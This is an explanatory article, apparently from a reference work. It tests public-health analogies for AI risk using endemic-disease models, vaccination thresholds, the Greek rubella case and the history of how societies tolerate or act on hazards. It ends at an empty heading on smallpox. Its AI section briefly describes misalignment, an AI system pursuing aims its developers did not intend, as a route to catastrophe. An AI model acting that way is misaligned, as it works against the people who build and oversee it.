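# Public health analogies for AI risk: when societies accept endemic hazards and when they act to prevent them

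## What does it mean to compare AI risk with an endemic disease?

Public health analogies for AI risk use what people know about disease to predict or judge how societies will handle harm from artificial intelligence. Some writers expect the public to get used to AI harms much as it got used to winter influenza. Others ask whether governments that struggled with COVID-19 could manage very powerful AI. Both arguments depend on how much deliberate action can change a hazard once it is spreading in a population. They also borrow terms from epidemiology, the study of who falls ill, where and why, and several of those terms have a narrower meaning there than in ordinary speech.

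### Endemic, epidemic, pandemic

A disease is endemic when it is constantly present in a population at a roughly steady level. The glossary of the CDC's *Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice*, a training text from the main US public health agency, applies the word to any agent or health condition, not only infections. The definition does not depend on severity. The common cold is endemic almost everywhere and kills few people. Malaria is endemic in much of tropical Africa, and it caused 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths worldwide in 2024, according to World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in the ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026). An endemic disease can therefore kill many people every year, although during the COVID-19 pandemic some policymakers spoke of the disease "becoming endemic" as though that meant the danger had passed.

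A disease can also stop being endemic. Between 2000 and 2024, the number of malaria-endemic countries fell from 108 to 80. The countries certified malaria-free in 2024 were Egypt and Cabo Verde, according to TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*. Calling a hazard endemic describes its present state, so a claim that it will remain endemic needs a separate argument.

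An epidemic is a rise in cases above what people expect for that place and period, as happens with influenza in most winters. A pandemic is an epidemic that covers several countries or continents and usually reaches a large share of their people. In the standard example, the influenza of 1918, about 500 million people fell sick, a third of the world's population, and at least 50 million died, according to WTOP's *Epidemic vs. Pandemic vs. Endemic* (2026). Whether a number of cases counts as an epidemic therefore depends on how many people expect. A thousand locally caught malaria cases would be a national emergency in Britain but would go unnoticed in Nigeria's annual figures. Similarly, an AI harm that would have caused alarm when it was new may pass as normal once people have come to expect it.

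The basic reproduction number, R0 (pronounced "R naught"), is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. As Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) explain in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, it depends on how long a person stays contagious, how likely each contact is to pass the infection on, and how often people meet. Contact rates vary with crowding and custom, so the same germ can have different R0s in different places. Textbooks usually give 12 to 18 for measles. In *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026) fitted a transmission model to 172 antibody studies from 57 countries. Only 22 of the studies gave a median R0 estimate in the textbook range, and three-quarters gave one below 12.

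The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one case infects now, given existing immunity and behaviour. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) gives the formula R = R0 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the population that is immune and people are assumed to mix evenly. If measles has an R0 of 12 in a town where 75 per cent of residents are immune, R is 3 and an outbreak grows. If vaccination raises immunity to 95 per cent, R falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out, although R0 is still 12. When R equals 1, each case causes one more on average and the number of cases holds steady, which is the condition for an endemic disease.

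Neither number measures how fast a disease spreads or how badly it hurts people, and neither has an obvious equivalent for AI. A writer who claims that some AI harm spreads like an infection would have to explain what counts as a case, how one case leads to another, and what would make a person immune.

### How far an intervention aims to go

Public health also has terms for its goals. *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) sets out the five levels of goals that specialists had discussed at a workshop the year before.

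| Goal | Result | Where | Must measures continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Cases, illness or deaths fall to a locally acceptable level | Locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | Cases of the disease fall to zero | One region | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | Infections fall to zero | One region | Yes | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | Infections fall to zero permanently | Worldwide | No | Smallpox |
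| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | Everywhere | No | None |

Eliminating a disease is different from eliminating the infection that causes it. A region can bring cases of neonatal tetanus to zero while the bacterium is still present. Smallpox has been eradicated but is not extinct, because laboratories still hold the virus. Eradication is very rare. Klepac and colleagues count two cases, smallpox in humans and rinderpest in cattle. Campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed. Dowdle gives three main conditions for success: a tool that interrupts transmission, a practical test that finds the remaining infections, and an agent that cannot survive without human hosts. He adds that a disease that looks impossible to eradicate today may look possible to eradicate once researchers produce a better tool.

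Countries that eliminate a disease have to keep working to stay free of it, as measles shows. The WHO had verified measles elimination in 95 countries by the end of 2025, according to Libnanews' *Rougeole* (2026). A country can lose that status when one chain of transmission lasts 12 months or more, and the United States lost it in November 2026. The United Kingdom, Spain and Austria had lost theirs earlier that year, according to UA.News' *WHO reports historically low global measles mortality*. Yet measles deaths in 2025 were the lowest on record, at an estimated 72,000, down 91 per cent since 2000, according to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026). Whether intervention against measles has worked therefore depends on whether the goal is control, where it has succeeded, or elimination, where it is increasingly failing.

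Every goal on the list except control requires that something reach zero, and a surveillance team can check whether it has. Control requires only a "locally acceptable level", so its definition depends on a judgement about how much illness people should put up with. Epidemiology cannot supply that judgement, and Dowdle's definition leaves open who makes it. This matters because the WHO African Region bears about 95 per cent of malaria deaths, while much of the money for fighting the disease comes from elsewhere.

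Official language can hide the judgement. *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* (Khawar, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 strategy documents covering 27 infectious conditions and found nine kinds of goal. Six of them, including the popular "elimination as a public health problem", matched Dowdle's definition of control. Klepac and colleagues describe such targets as set for political reasons, and The Carter Center, a charity that runs eradication programmes, calls the threshold arbitrary. The threshold for leprosy is one case per 10,000 people. The wording matters because, Khawar and colleagues warn, funding and caution can fall while transmission continues if donors and the public believe that a disease has gone. They cite the return of tuberculosis in rich countries in the 1990s as an example.

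Dowdle also states that the definitions of control and elimination hold for noninfectious diseases, so they can be applied to AI harms without assuming that those harms are contagious. A government that prosecutes the worst AI-assisted fraud and tolerates the rest is practising control, even if no official has said how many victims are acceptable.

### What "AI risk" covers

AI risk is as broad a category as disease, and part of it is already here. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the nonprofit's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. Biased automated decisions belong with them. These harms recur, affect many people and could in principle be counted, so it at least makes sense to ask whether they will settle at a steady level.

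The other part is a possible catastrophe from much more capable systems. It could come through misuse or through misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. One of Hendrycks's examples of misuse, in Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, is people using AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. Disease is a literal consequence of AI in that scenario, not an analogy for it. A catastrophe on the scale of extinction would happen once and leave no survivors, so it has no steady level that people could grow used to.

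Many writers connect the everyday harms to the catastrophe by assuming a slow takeoff, in which AI becomes very powerful over years and passes through weaker systems whose problems people can see. A slow takeoff leaves room for a warning shot, a limited disaster or near miss that shows a larger danger is real. If takeoff is slow, the way societies treat visible, repeated, survivable harms may be good evidence of how they will treat the larger danger. If it is fast, the history of endemic disease is much less useful, because endemic diseases gave people many chances to respond.

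### Three uses of the comparison

Writers who compare AI with disease may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

Disease can serve as a model of how a hazard spreads and then levels off. For example, someone might argue that AI-written scams will multiply until potential victims become wary enough to hold losses steady. The claimed mechanism resembles that of an infection that has stabilized, with each case causing one new case on average (R = 1). The argument would fail if scammers adapted faster than their targets learned, even if scams had at first spread like an epidemic.

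Disease can also serve as a precedent for how ministries, companies and voters behave when experts warn them of a danger that is uncertain and expensive to prevent. This use of the analogy hardly depends on whether a virus resembles a computer program. For example, some people draw on the response to COVID-19 to argue how institutions will likely respond to AI.

People also compare AI risk with disease to argue for its priority. The best-known example is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top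 AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the purpose was to "open up discussion" of severe risks that people found hard to raise. The statement ranks AI risk alongside pandemics without claiming that AI behaves like a pathogen. The critics whom TechTarget reported also argued about priority, and wanted society to deal with existing AI bias instead.

These uses of the comparison are easy to mix, even within one press release. In it, Hendrycks said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and concluded that institutions for AI should come early. The pandemic then serves as a cautionary precedent instead of a measure of importance. A few sentences later he cited nuclear war as an encouraging precedent, because the world had cooperated successfully. Both lessons may be sound, but a less hopeful writer could have chosen different precedents.

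### When an analogy is good evidence

The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which different sets of elements share the same system of relations. The comparison between AI and a disease can therefore be a good one even if AI doesn't look like a virus. It is harder to tell when a similarity supports a conclusion, because both good and bad arguments fit the basic form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013): two things are alike in certain known respects, and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too.

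Counting similarities does not separate good analogies from bad ones. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", for swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", for line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that doesn't imply that congruent line segments do. Some similarities count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of life on Mars. But the cold that the two places share makes life harder, so Mars was a better candidate in its warmer past than it is today.

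Mary Hesse's classic modern account requires a causal link between the shared features and the conclusion. This is a little too strict, because Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and correctly guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and this one. Paul Bartha's later version requires a clear causal, statistical or mathematical connection between the shared features and the conclusion in the familiar case, and no known difference in the new case that would break it. For most claims about AI and disease, this means that the shared feature must be the one that produces the conclusion.

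The claim that people will tolerate AI harms because they tolerate malaria depends on why they tolerate malaria. People in rich countries may tolerate it because almost all the deaths happen elsewhere, rather than because it is common, the obvious feature it shares with AI harms. If so, malaria is a precedent for tolerating AI harms to distant or powerless people, but it gives no reason to expect patience from voters who lose their own savings or jobs.

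The 2023 statement has an easier test to meet. To justify a place beside pandemics and nuclear war, extinction from AI must be likely enough and bad enough to deserve the attention, and people must be able to reduce the risk. Software doesn't have to resemble a virus. Even if the ranking is right, it gives no reason to think that measures that work against a virus would work against AI.

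## Why does a disease settle at a steady level, and what would change it?

Before vaccination, measles persisted in large cities for generations. Almost everyone caught it in childhood, and the average number of cases over several years stayed close to the number of births. People who recover from measles are immune for life, while births keep adding people who are not immune. Together, these facts produced a steady level that no authority had aimed for. Epidemiologists can derive that level from them in a few steps, and the derivation also shows which interventions would change it a lot and which would have little effect.

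### The balance between infections and births

The standard model sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, and takes its name, SIR, from their initials. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) sets out the version with births and deaths. Everyone starts life susceptible, mixes evenly with everyone else and becomes immune for life after one infection. Births equal deaths, and the disease itself kills nobody. If S is the susceptible share of the population and I the infected share, two equations describe how they change:

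Rate of change of S = μ(1 − S) − βSI

Rate of change of I = βSI − (γ + μ)I

Here μ is the yearly birth rate, which equals the death rate, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. β is the number of people one infected person would infect in a year if everyone were susceptible. The term βSI is the rate of new infections, and it appears in both equations because each infection moves a person from the susceptible group to the infected group.

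An infected person stays infectious for 1/(γ + μ) years on average, so R0 = β/(γ + μ). The number of infected people holds steady when new infections equal recoveries and deaths, which means βS = γ + μ. Dividing both sides by β gives S = 1/R0. This is equivalent to R = 1, because R is R0 multiplied by the susceptible share, S.

The number of susceptible people holds steady when new infections, βSI, equal μ(1 − S). Putting in 1/R0 for S and multiplying by the size of the population gives the number of cases:

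Cases per year = births per year × (1 − 1/R0)

This steady state is called the endemic equilibrium. In it, a fraction 1/R0 of people go their whole lives without catching the disease.

A city of one million people with a life span of 70 years has about 14,286 births a year. If a disease there has an R0 of 15 and each infection lasts 10 days, the susceptible share settles at 1/15, or 6.7 per cent, which is about 66,700 people. Cases settle at 14,286 × 14/15, or about 13,300 a year, with only about 365 people infected at any one time. For a given R0, a longer infection would raise the number of people infected at any one time but leave the number of cases a year almost unchanged.

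Measles figures from the United States before vaccination provide a rough check on the formula. The disease affected more than 4 million people a year, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), when the country had about 4 million births a year.

If an outbreak pushes cases above the steady level, infection uses up susceptible people faster than births replace them, so R falls below 1 and cases drop. The pool of susceptible people then refills and cases rise again. A disease that enters a population where everyone is susceptible causes one huge epidemic and then a series of smaller ones. For a disease like measles, *Statistical physics of vaccination* puts the interval between epidemics at about two years, which matches the records of British and American cities before vaccination. In the simplest model these waves gradually die down, but in real cities the school calendar helped keep them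 going, so the "steady" level is an average over several years.

### What the steady level depends on

Immunity and a supply of new susceptible people together produce this steady level. Without new susceptible people, the disease would sweep through the city and die out. If recovery gave no immunity, people would become susceptible again as soon as they recovered. The disease would still level off, but only because people already infected cannot catch it again, and with an R0 of 15 about 93 per cent of the city would be infected at any one time.

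Loss of immunity, like births, can add susceptible people to the population. If immunity wore off after ten years on average, the city would have about 106,000 cases a year instead of 13,300, but the susceptible share would still be 6.7 per cent.

Anyone who argues that an AI harm will level off in the same way has to identify both what makes past victims resistant and what supplies new victims. Infections can also level off because people become more careful as danger rises, but that is a separate mechanism and is part of the dispute over COVID-19 policy.

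### Why halving transmission hardly reduces cases

If the city halves transmission, perhaps by improving the ventilation in its schools, R0 falls from 15 to 7.5, but the steady number of cases falls by only 7 per cent, from about 13,300 a year to about 12,400. Each infected person is half as likely to infect a susceptible contact but has twice as many such contacts, because the susceptible pool has doubled to about 133,000 people. Nearly everyone still catches the disease, but later in life.

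If the city keeps halving transmission, the effect on cases grows each time.

| Transmission | R0 | Susceptible share | Cases a year | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | 15 | 6.7% | 13,333 | – |
| One half | 7.5 | 13.3% | 12,381 | 7% |
| One quarter | 3.75 | 26.7% | 10,476 | 15% |
| One eighth | 1.875 | 53.3% | 6,667 | 36% |
| One sixteenth | 0.94 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

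Each row represents the same proportional cut in transmission. An official who saw only the first result might decide that the disease was beyond human control and cancel a programme that would have ended it if continued. A weak measured effect therefore does not show that the outcome is fixed, or that the measure was powerful, because a useless measure and a lucky year could also produce a 7 per cent fall. The age of the patients would help to distinguish a powerful measure from a useless one, because halving transmission raises the average age of infection from about 5 to about 11 years, while a useless measure would not change it.

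The measured benefit also depends on when it is evaluated. Just after the city halves transmission, each case causes only half a new case, because the susceptible pool has not yet grown. Infections fall sharply and stay very low for about five years, until the pool has doubled, and then the disease returns. An evaluation in the third year would therefore show a large success, while an average over later decades would show only the 7 per cent. Klepac and colleagues describe the same problem after mass vaccination campaigns, in a "honeymoon period" when cases are rare and susceptible people accumulate. Large measles outbreaks followed such periods in Mongolia in 2001 and Burkina Faso in 2009.

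Vaccinating newborns has a larger effect than halving transmission because it cuts the supply of susceptible people. If a share *v* of newborns receives a vaccine that gives complete and lifelong protection, the formula becomes:

Cases per year = births per year × (1 − *v* − 1/R0)

Vaccinating half of the city's newborns leaves about 6,200 cases a year. Each further percentage point of coverage prevents another 143 cases a year, and transmission ends once coverage passes the vaccination threshold of 1 − 1/R0, which is 93.3 per cent for an R0 of 15. Researchers can estimate this threshold without knowing R0. *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference* (2018) notes that for an endemic disease it equals one minus the susceptible share, so if a blood survey found 6.7 per cent of the city susceptible, the threshold would be 93.3 per cent.

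### What happens close to the threshold

Small changes in effort matter most near the threshold. In 2025 the Stanford researchers Mathew Kiang and Nathan Lo, with colleagues, simulated 25 years of measles in the United States under different vaccination rates. At recent rates, the country could have as many as 851,300 cases over that period, the Los Angeles Times reported. With 5 per cent more vaccination, the figure fell to 5,800, and with 10 per cent less it rose to 11.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *'On the precipice of disaster'*. In the imaginary city, by contrast, a programme that started from nothing and reached 5 per cent of newborns would prevent only about 700 of 13,300 yearly cases.

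The simulated totals are less certain than the direction of the effect because they depend on how often travellers bring measles in and how people mix. Kiang told Stanford Medicine (2025) that measles might become endemic within about 20 years if vaccination rates matched their 2004 to 2023 average, which the team considered a conservative assumption.

Rubella, or German measles, is a useful comparison because most countries vaccinate children against it and measles in the same injection. Kumar and Lo (2026), in *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era*, put the R0 of measles at 10 to 20 and that of rubella at 4 to 7. The immunity thresholds are therefore 90 to 95 per cent for measles and 75 to 86 per cent for rubella. They report that seven countries lost their measles elimination status in 2025 and 2026. Dahlke, Dautel and colleagues report in *Progress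 Toward Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination* that rubella has not become endemic again in any country that eliminated it. Travellers also reintroduce measles more often, because it is more common worldwide, but the difference in thresholds is a large part of the reason why much the same vaccination effort has held rubella at zero and failed to do so for measles.

### How a partial measure can do harm

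Rubella also provides public health's best-known case of a partial measure that may have made things worse, by raising the average age of infection. In the imaginary city before vaccination, there are 13,300 infections a year among 66,700 susceptible people, so each has a yearly risk of about 20 per cent and waits about 5 years on average to catch the disease. When the city vaccinates half of its newborns, the number of susceptible people stays the same but infections fall to 6,200 a year. The yearly risk drops to about 9 per cent, and the average wait rises to about 11 years.

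For most diseases this is an improvement, since total cases fall by more than half. But cases among people over 15 rise from about 540 a year to about 1,240, and they don't drop below their starting level until coverage passes roughly 88 per cent. If the disease did nearly all its damage in adults, any lower level of coverage would leave the city worse off in the long run.

Rubella comes close to that description. It is usually mild, but infection in early pregnancy can kill the fetus or cause congenital rubella syndrome, a group of birth defects that includes deafness, heart disease and eye damage. The vaccine reached Greece around 1975. Doctors gave it to one-year-olds, but the government had no policy to achieve high coverage or to protect adolescents and young women. Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam (1999), in *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in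 Greece*, pieced together what happened from published studies and official records. Coverage stayed below 50 per cent throughout the 1980s. The share of pregnant women in Athens who were susceptible to rubella rose from 12 per cent in 1971–75 to 24 per cent in 1984–89 and 36 per cent in 1990–91.

A rubella epidemic followed in 1993. Doctors reported fewer cases than in the 1983 epidemic, but more people aged 15 or over fell ill. The average patient was 17 years old, compared with about 8.5 in the early 1960s. Laboratory tests confirmed congenital rubella in 25 babies, or 24.6 per 100,000 live births, and at least seven of them died. It was probably the largest epidemic of congenital rubella in Greece since 1950.

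Greece had no surveillance system for congenital rubella, so earlier epidemics may have harmed babies whom nobody counted. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues argue that an epidemic as large as the one in 1993 would hardly have escaped both the medical literature and the official records. Greek birth rates were also falling in the 1980s, which raises the age of infection even without a vaccine. Still, the share of pregnant women who were susceptible rose before the epidemic, and the patients were older, as the theory predicts. The case for blaming partial vaccination is good, but 25 babies are too few to measure the size of the effect.

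The United States used the same vaccine with a different result. American doctors vaccinated infants and also tested women of childbearing age for immunity. Yearly cases of congenital rubella fell from an estimated 20,000 in 1964 to 7 in 1983 (King, 1999, *Vaccination policies*). Lambach, Silal and colleagues (2024), reporting on a WHO advisory committee meeting, list Greece and Costa Rica as the two countries where this "paradoxical effect" may have occurred. They add that higher coverage was enough to prevent further cases in both.

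Whether the same harm is likely elsewhere depends partly on how fast rubella spreads. Frey (2024), in *Congenital Rubella Syndrome Does Not Increase with Introduction of Rubella-Containing Vaccine*, simulated a population with the age structure of sub-Saharan Africa. Without a vaccine, the number of infections was about the same at an R0 of 3 as at an R0 of 7, as expected near a high equilibrium. But rubella harmed about 4 pregnancies per 1,000 births at the lower R0 and about 1 at the higher, because slower transmission left more women susceptible when they became pregnant. Vaccinating 60 per cent of infants, with no campaign for older children, halved the long-run harm at an R0 of 3, made no difference at 5 and doubled it at 7. In every simulation the harm fell for about the first 15 years, before children who had escaped both the vaccine and the virus grew up, and the Greek epidemic similarly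 came about 18 years after the vaccine was introduced.

Fear of the paradoxical effect also caused harm. For more than two decades, the WHO advised countries to introduce rubella vaccine only if they could reach 80 per cent coverage. By 2023, 19 countries still had not introduced it, and they accounted for about 24,000 of the world's 32,000 estimated cases of congenital rubella in 2019. Lebo, Vynnycky and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated Current and Future Congenital Rubella Syndrome Incidence*, calculated that introducing the vaccine in all of them, with campaigns to reach older children, would prevent about 986,000 cases over 30 years. This held even if the campaigns reached only 60 per cent of their targets. Newer estimates had also put rubella's R0 in most poorer regions at between 2 and 3, low enough for partial vaccination to do good. The WHO's expert group dropped the 80 per cent rule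 in September 2024.

So partial measures can backfire, but only under conditions that researchers can often check in advance. In this case, infant vaccination backfires only if the disease is much worse for adults than for children, transmission is intense, and the older children whom the programme misses go unvaccinated. A government that waits until it can act thoroughly may do more damage than the partial measure would have.

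### When pushing R0 below 1 is not enough

In the basic SIR model, an infection always dies out once R0 falls below 1. Some models instead have two stable states, one with no disease and one with a great deal of it. This can happen with a weak vaccine if vaccinated people sometimes catch the disease and lose their protection when they do. Where infection is common, it keeps making protected people susceptible again, which allows it to persist. Where it is rare, vaccinated people stay protected and outbreaks die out. *The Curse of Black Sigatoka* describes another cause in a fungal disease of bananas, where the fungus reproduces partly by mating, which works poorly when mates are scarce. In such cases, an established disease disappears only if R0 falls below a second, lower threshold, which is 0.53 in an illustration in *Backward bifurcation and hysteresis in models of recurrent tuberculosis*.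 Between that threshold and 1, as *The Failure of R0* explains, the outcome depends on how much infection there is at the start. A few early cases die out, but a disease that is already widespread persists. Measures that can keep a disease out of a country may therefore be too weak to eliminate it once it is established.

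## Why do societies tolerate some hazards for generations and then act on them?

Epidemiologists can calculate how much effort it would take to get rid of a disease, but not whether anyone will make that effort. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, yet smallpox still killed about two million people in 1967. Ten years later, it had stopped spreading everywhere. The virus was much the same throughout, so both the long delay and the quick finish were mostly due to what people did.

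### Do people measure other risks against disease?

People may tolerate a hazard because it adds little to the dangers they already live with. The American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a version of this idea in his 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, which argued that society arrives at an acceptable balance of benefit and risk by trial, error and correction. If so, officials can infer the public's standard from accident statistics for familiar technologies and apply it to new ones. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

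Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list the patterns that Starr reported. The public seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities it chose than from those it did not. Acceptable risk rose with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People also appeared to use the death rate from disease as a "psychological yardstick" for other risks. About one American in a hundred died each year, mostly from disease, or roughly one death per million hours of life. As car travel became nearly universal, the risk of an hour's driving settled slightly below that level, and Starr thought this probably represented society's true judgement.

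Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit. For involuntary ones, it rose with about the sixth power, but that curve was based on three data points. The two curves crossed, so there was no constant 1,000-fold gap between them. The benefit figures also depended heavily on the method used. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Americans' disposable income had roughly quadrupled while driving spread, so many people may have started to drive because they could afford to, regardless of the risk.

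A more basic problem with revealed preference is that people may put up with a risk they consider far too high. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports that half of the judgements were "should be safer" and only 40 per cent were "acceptable" at the present level of risk. People in a society that had already found its preferred balance would not give those answers. Existing risks bore little relation to benefits, but the risks that participants would have accepted rose weakly with benefits, so Starr may have been right about what people want and wrong to look for it in accident records.

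Fischhoff's team also found that people reacted to two qualities of a hazard that a yearly death rate doesn't measure. One was dread, which was strongest for catastrophic and fatal risks. The other was how new and poorly understood the risk seemed.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. This time only 26 per cent of the judgements were "should be safer", perhaps because many of the risks had fallen. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score of all 30 items, yet on average considered the current level of risk about right. They wanted cars to be five to eight times safer. The two samples were small and different in kind, so they are weak evidence of a change over time. But neither survey supports the idea that people tolerate any hazard below a fixed death rate.

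### Hazards that everyone shares

People can also tolerate a hazard because they cannot see it. In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose asked readers to imagine a country where everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers there who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people would find that the two groups smoked the same amount but differed in inherited susceptibility, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

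Real data can mislead in a similar way. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot cites a study of British civil servants in which smokers accounted for 95 per cent of lung cancer deaths. Yet age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7 per cent of the variation between individuals, because most smokers do not die of lung cancer. The comparison researchers choose also affects the remedy they find. They may learn that boiling water helps if they compare families within a village that has dirty water, but conclude that the village needs a new supply if they compare it with one that has clean water.

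A hazard that reaches everyone at once leaves no unexposed group for comparison. This could matter for AI if most countries adopt similar systems within a few years.

Rose's second argument, the prevention paradox, applies even when everyone knows the cause. Suppose 50 million people drive and 5,000 of them die on the roads each year. A device that halves the risk saves 2,500 lives a year, but each driver's yearly chance of death falls only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Nearly all of them would have survived without the device, and those it saves never find out, but everyone notices the inconvenience. Voters and patients can therefore be indifferent to a measure that saves thousands of lives without being irrational or callous.

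### "Endemic" as a reason to stop

In January 2022, as the Omicron variant spread, some politicians proposed treating COVID-19 as an endemic disease. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, wanted Europe to handle it more like seasonal influenza. The evolutionary biologist Aris Katzourakis objected in *Nature*. Independent SAGE's *Endemic Doesn't Mean Harmless* quotes the passage in which he called "endemic" one of the most misused words of the pandemic and warned of "a misplaced complacency".

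People were accepting diseases they considered endemic long before COVID-19. In *Endemic fatalism and why it will not resolve COVID-19*, Steere-Williams (2022) quotes an 1859 speech by Benjamin Guy Babington, president of the Epidemiological Society of London. Babington observed that people heard of cholera outbreaks in India "without surprise, and with comparatively little interest" because they regarded the disease as endemic there. When it came nearer to Britain, they began to consult maps and compare dates. Steere-Williams argues that experts in rich countries later set cholera and typhoid aside in the same way, as problems of economic development.

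These examples show that the word "endemic" and indifference go together, but not which causes the other. Babington's contemporaries probably cared little about cholera in India because it was in India, and a different word would hardly have changed that. The label may do more harm when a government is undecided, because it makes a policy choice sound like a fact about the virus. *Public policy (not the coronavirus) should shape what endemic means* argues that the endemic level depends partly on how much risk a society is willing to accept.

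### Panic and neglect

Even when an outbreak alarms people, their concern often fades before the danger does. Global health officials call this the cycle of panic and neglect. Governments increase funding during an emergency, cut it when cases fall, and then have to rebuild what they dismantled.

New York City cut back tuberculosis control while cases were falling and rebuilt it after they surged. Officials had been closing clinics and cutting budgets for years when the city recorded 1,307 cases in 1978, then a record low. By 1992 there were 3,811 cases, many of them resistant to the main drugs. HIV and homelessness caused part of the rise, but patients who dropped out of treatment also spread resistant strains. The city then hired health workers to watch patients take their pills, and cases fell by 21 per cent in two years. Estimates put the cost of regaining control at more than $1 billion,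 far more than the earlier cuts had saved.

The officials neglected tuberculosis even though they knew what it was and how to treat it. They lost interest because the programme was working, and few patients were left to remind them why it existed.

### When nobody can fix the problem alone

Sometimes many people know about a hazard and want to remove it, but none of them has both the power and a reason to do so. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this an inadequate equilibrium. *Book Review* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, compares the book to theodicy, the part of theology that asks why a good God permits evil. Markets are very good at finding easy gains, so the survival of obvious and deadly mistakes is puzzling.

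Yudkowsky's main example is babies whose bowels do not work and who must be fed through a vein. American hospitals normally gave them fat from soybean oil, which can damage the liver. Doctors at Boston Children's Hospital tried fish oil instead. Of 49 babies who received soybean oil, 12 died and 6 needed a liver transplant, a combined 37 per cent, compared with 9 per cent of those who received fish oil. Yet years later the standard formula still contained soybean oil, and companies could not legally sell the fish-oil version across state lines.

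Yudkowsky gives three general reasons why such failures last. Decision-makers may gain little from a better decision. The people who would gain may lack information they can trust. Or the system may be broken in several places, so no single repair helps. In this case, few parents could compare hospitals' results, so a hospital that switched would not attract more patients. The manufacturer faced expensive trials for a small market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) risked more blame for approving a harmful product than for delaying a good one.

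The story is less stark than it appears in the book. The Boston team compared its patients with earlier ones instead of assigning babies to each oil at random, so improvements in general care may explain some of the difference. The FDA had given the Boston pharmacist Kathleen Gura emergency permission to use the fish-oil product early on, and doctors at several other hospitals later obtained similar permission. Still, the agency did not approve it for general sale until 2018, about nine years after the Boston team published those figures.

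Such a deadlock resembles an endemic equilibrium only in being stable. In the basic epidemiological model, cases hold steady regardless of what people want or believe. The deadlock persists because each person's best choice depends on what the others do, and the number of deaths may be rising or falling. Controlling an infection takes continuous effort, whereas a change of rules can end a deadlock permanently, because a hospital that can buy the better product has no reason to go back to the old one. A hazard can involve both, as when an infection persists at a high level partly because its victims are too poor for anyone to profit from developing a cure.

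### London's sewers

In the 1850s much of London's sewage flowed into the Thames, and many residents drank from it. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848–49 and more than 10,000 in 1853–54. Officials responded to the first epidemic by closing household cesspools and flushing the waste through the sewers into the Thames, which made the river dirtier.

By 1856 the engineer Joseph Bazalgette had planned large sewers to catch London's waste before it reached the Thames and carry it east of the city. His employer, the Metropolitan Board of Works, then spent two years arguing with the government about where the sewers should end and who should pay. In June 1858 hot weather and low water produced the "Great Stink", and members of Parliament could hardly use the rooms that faced the river. Benjamin Disraeli introduced a bill in mid-July that became law on 2 August. It allowed the Board to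 borrow £3 million, repay it through a levy on Londoners and build without the government's approval of the design.

Most of the politicians wrongly believed that the smell itself caused disease, but the sewers still did much to prevent it by removing sewage from the water supply. London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, killed about 5,600 people, most of them in the East End, where the new system was not yet working.

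Some of the credit given to the sewers belongs to an act of 1852, which had already ordered the water companies to filter their water and to stop taking it from the dirtiest stretch of the river. Modern sewers alone did not protect Hamburg, which drew unfiltered water from the Elbe and lost about 8,600 people to cholera in 1892. The neighbouring town of Altona filtered its water and had far fewer deaths.

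### The smallpox campaign

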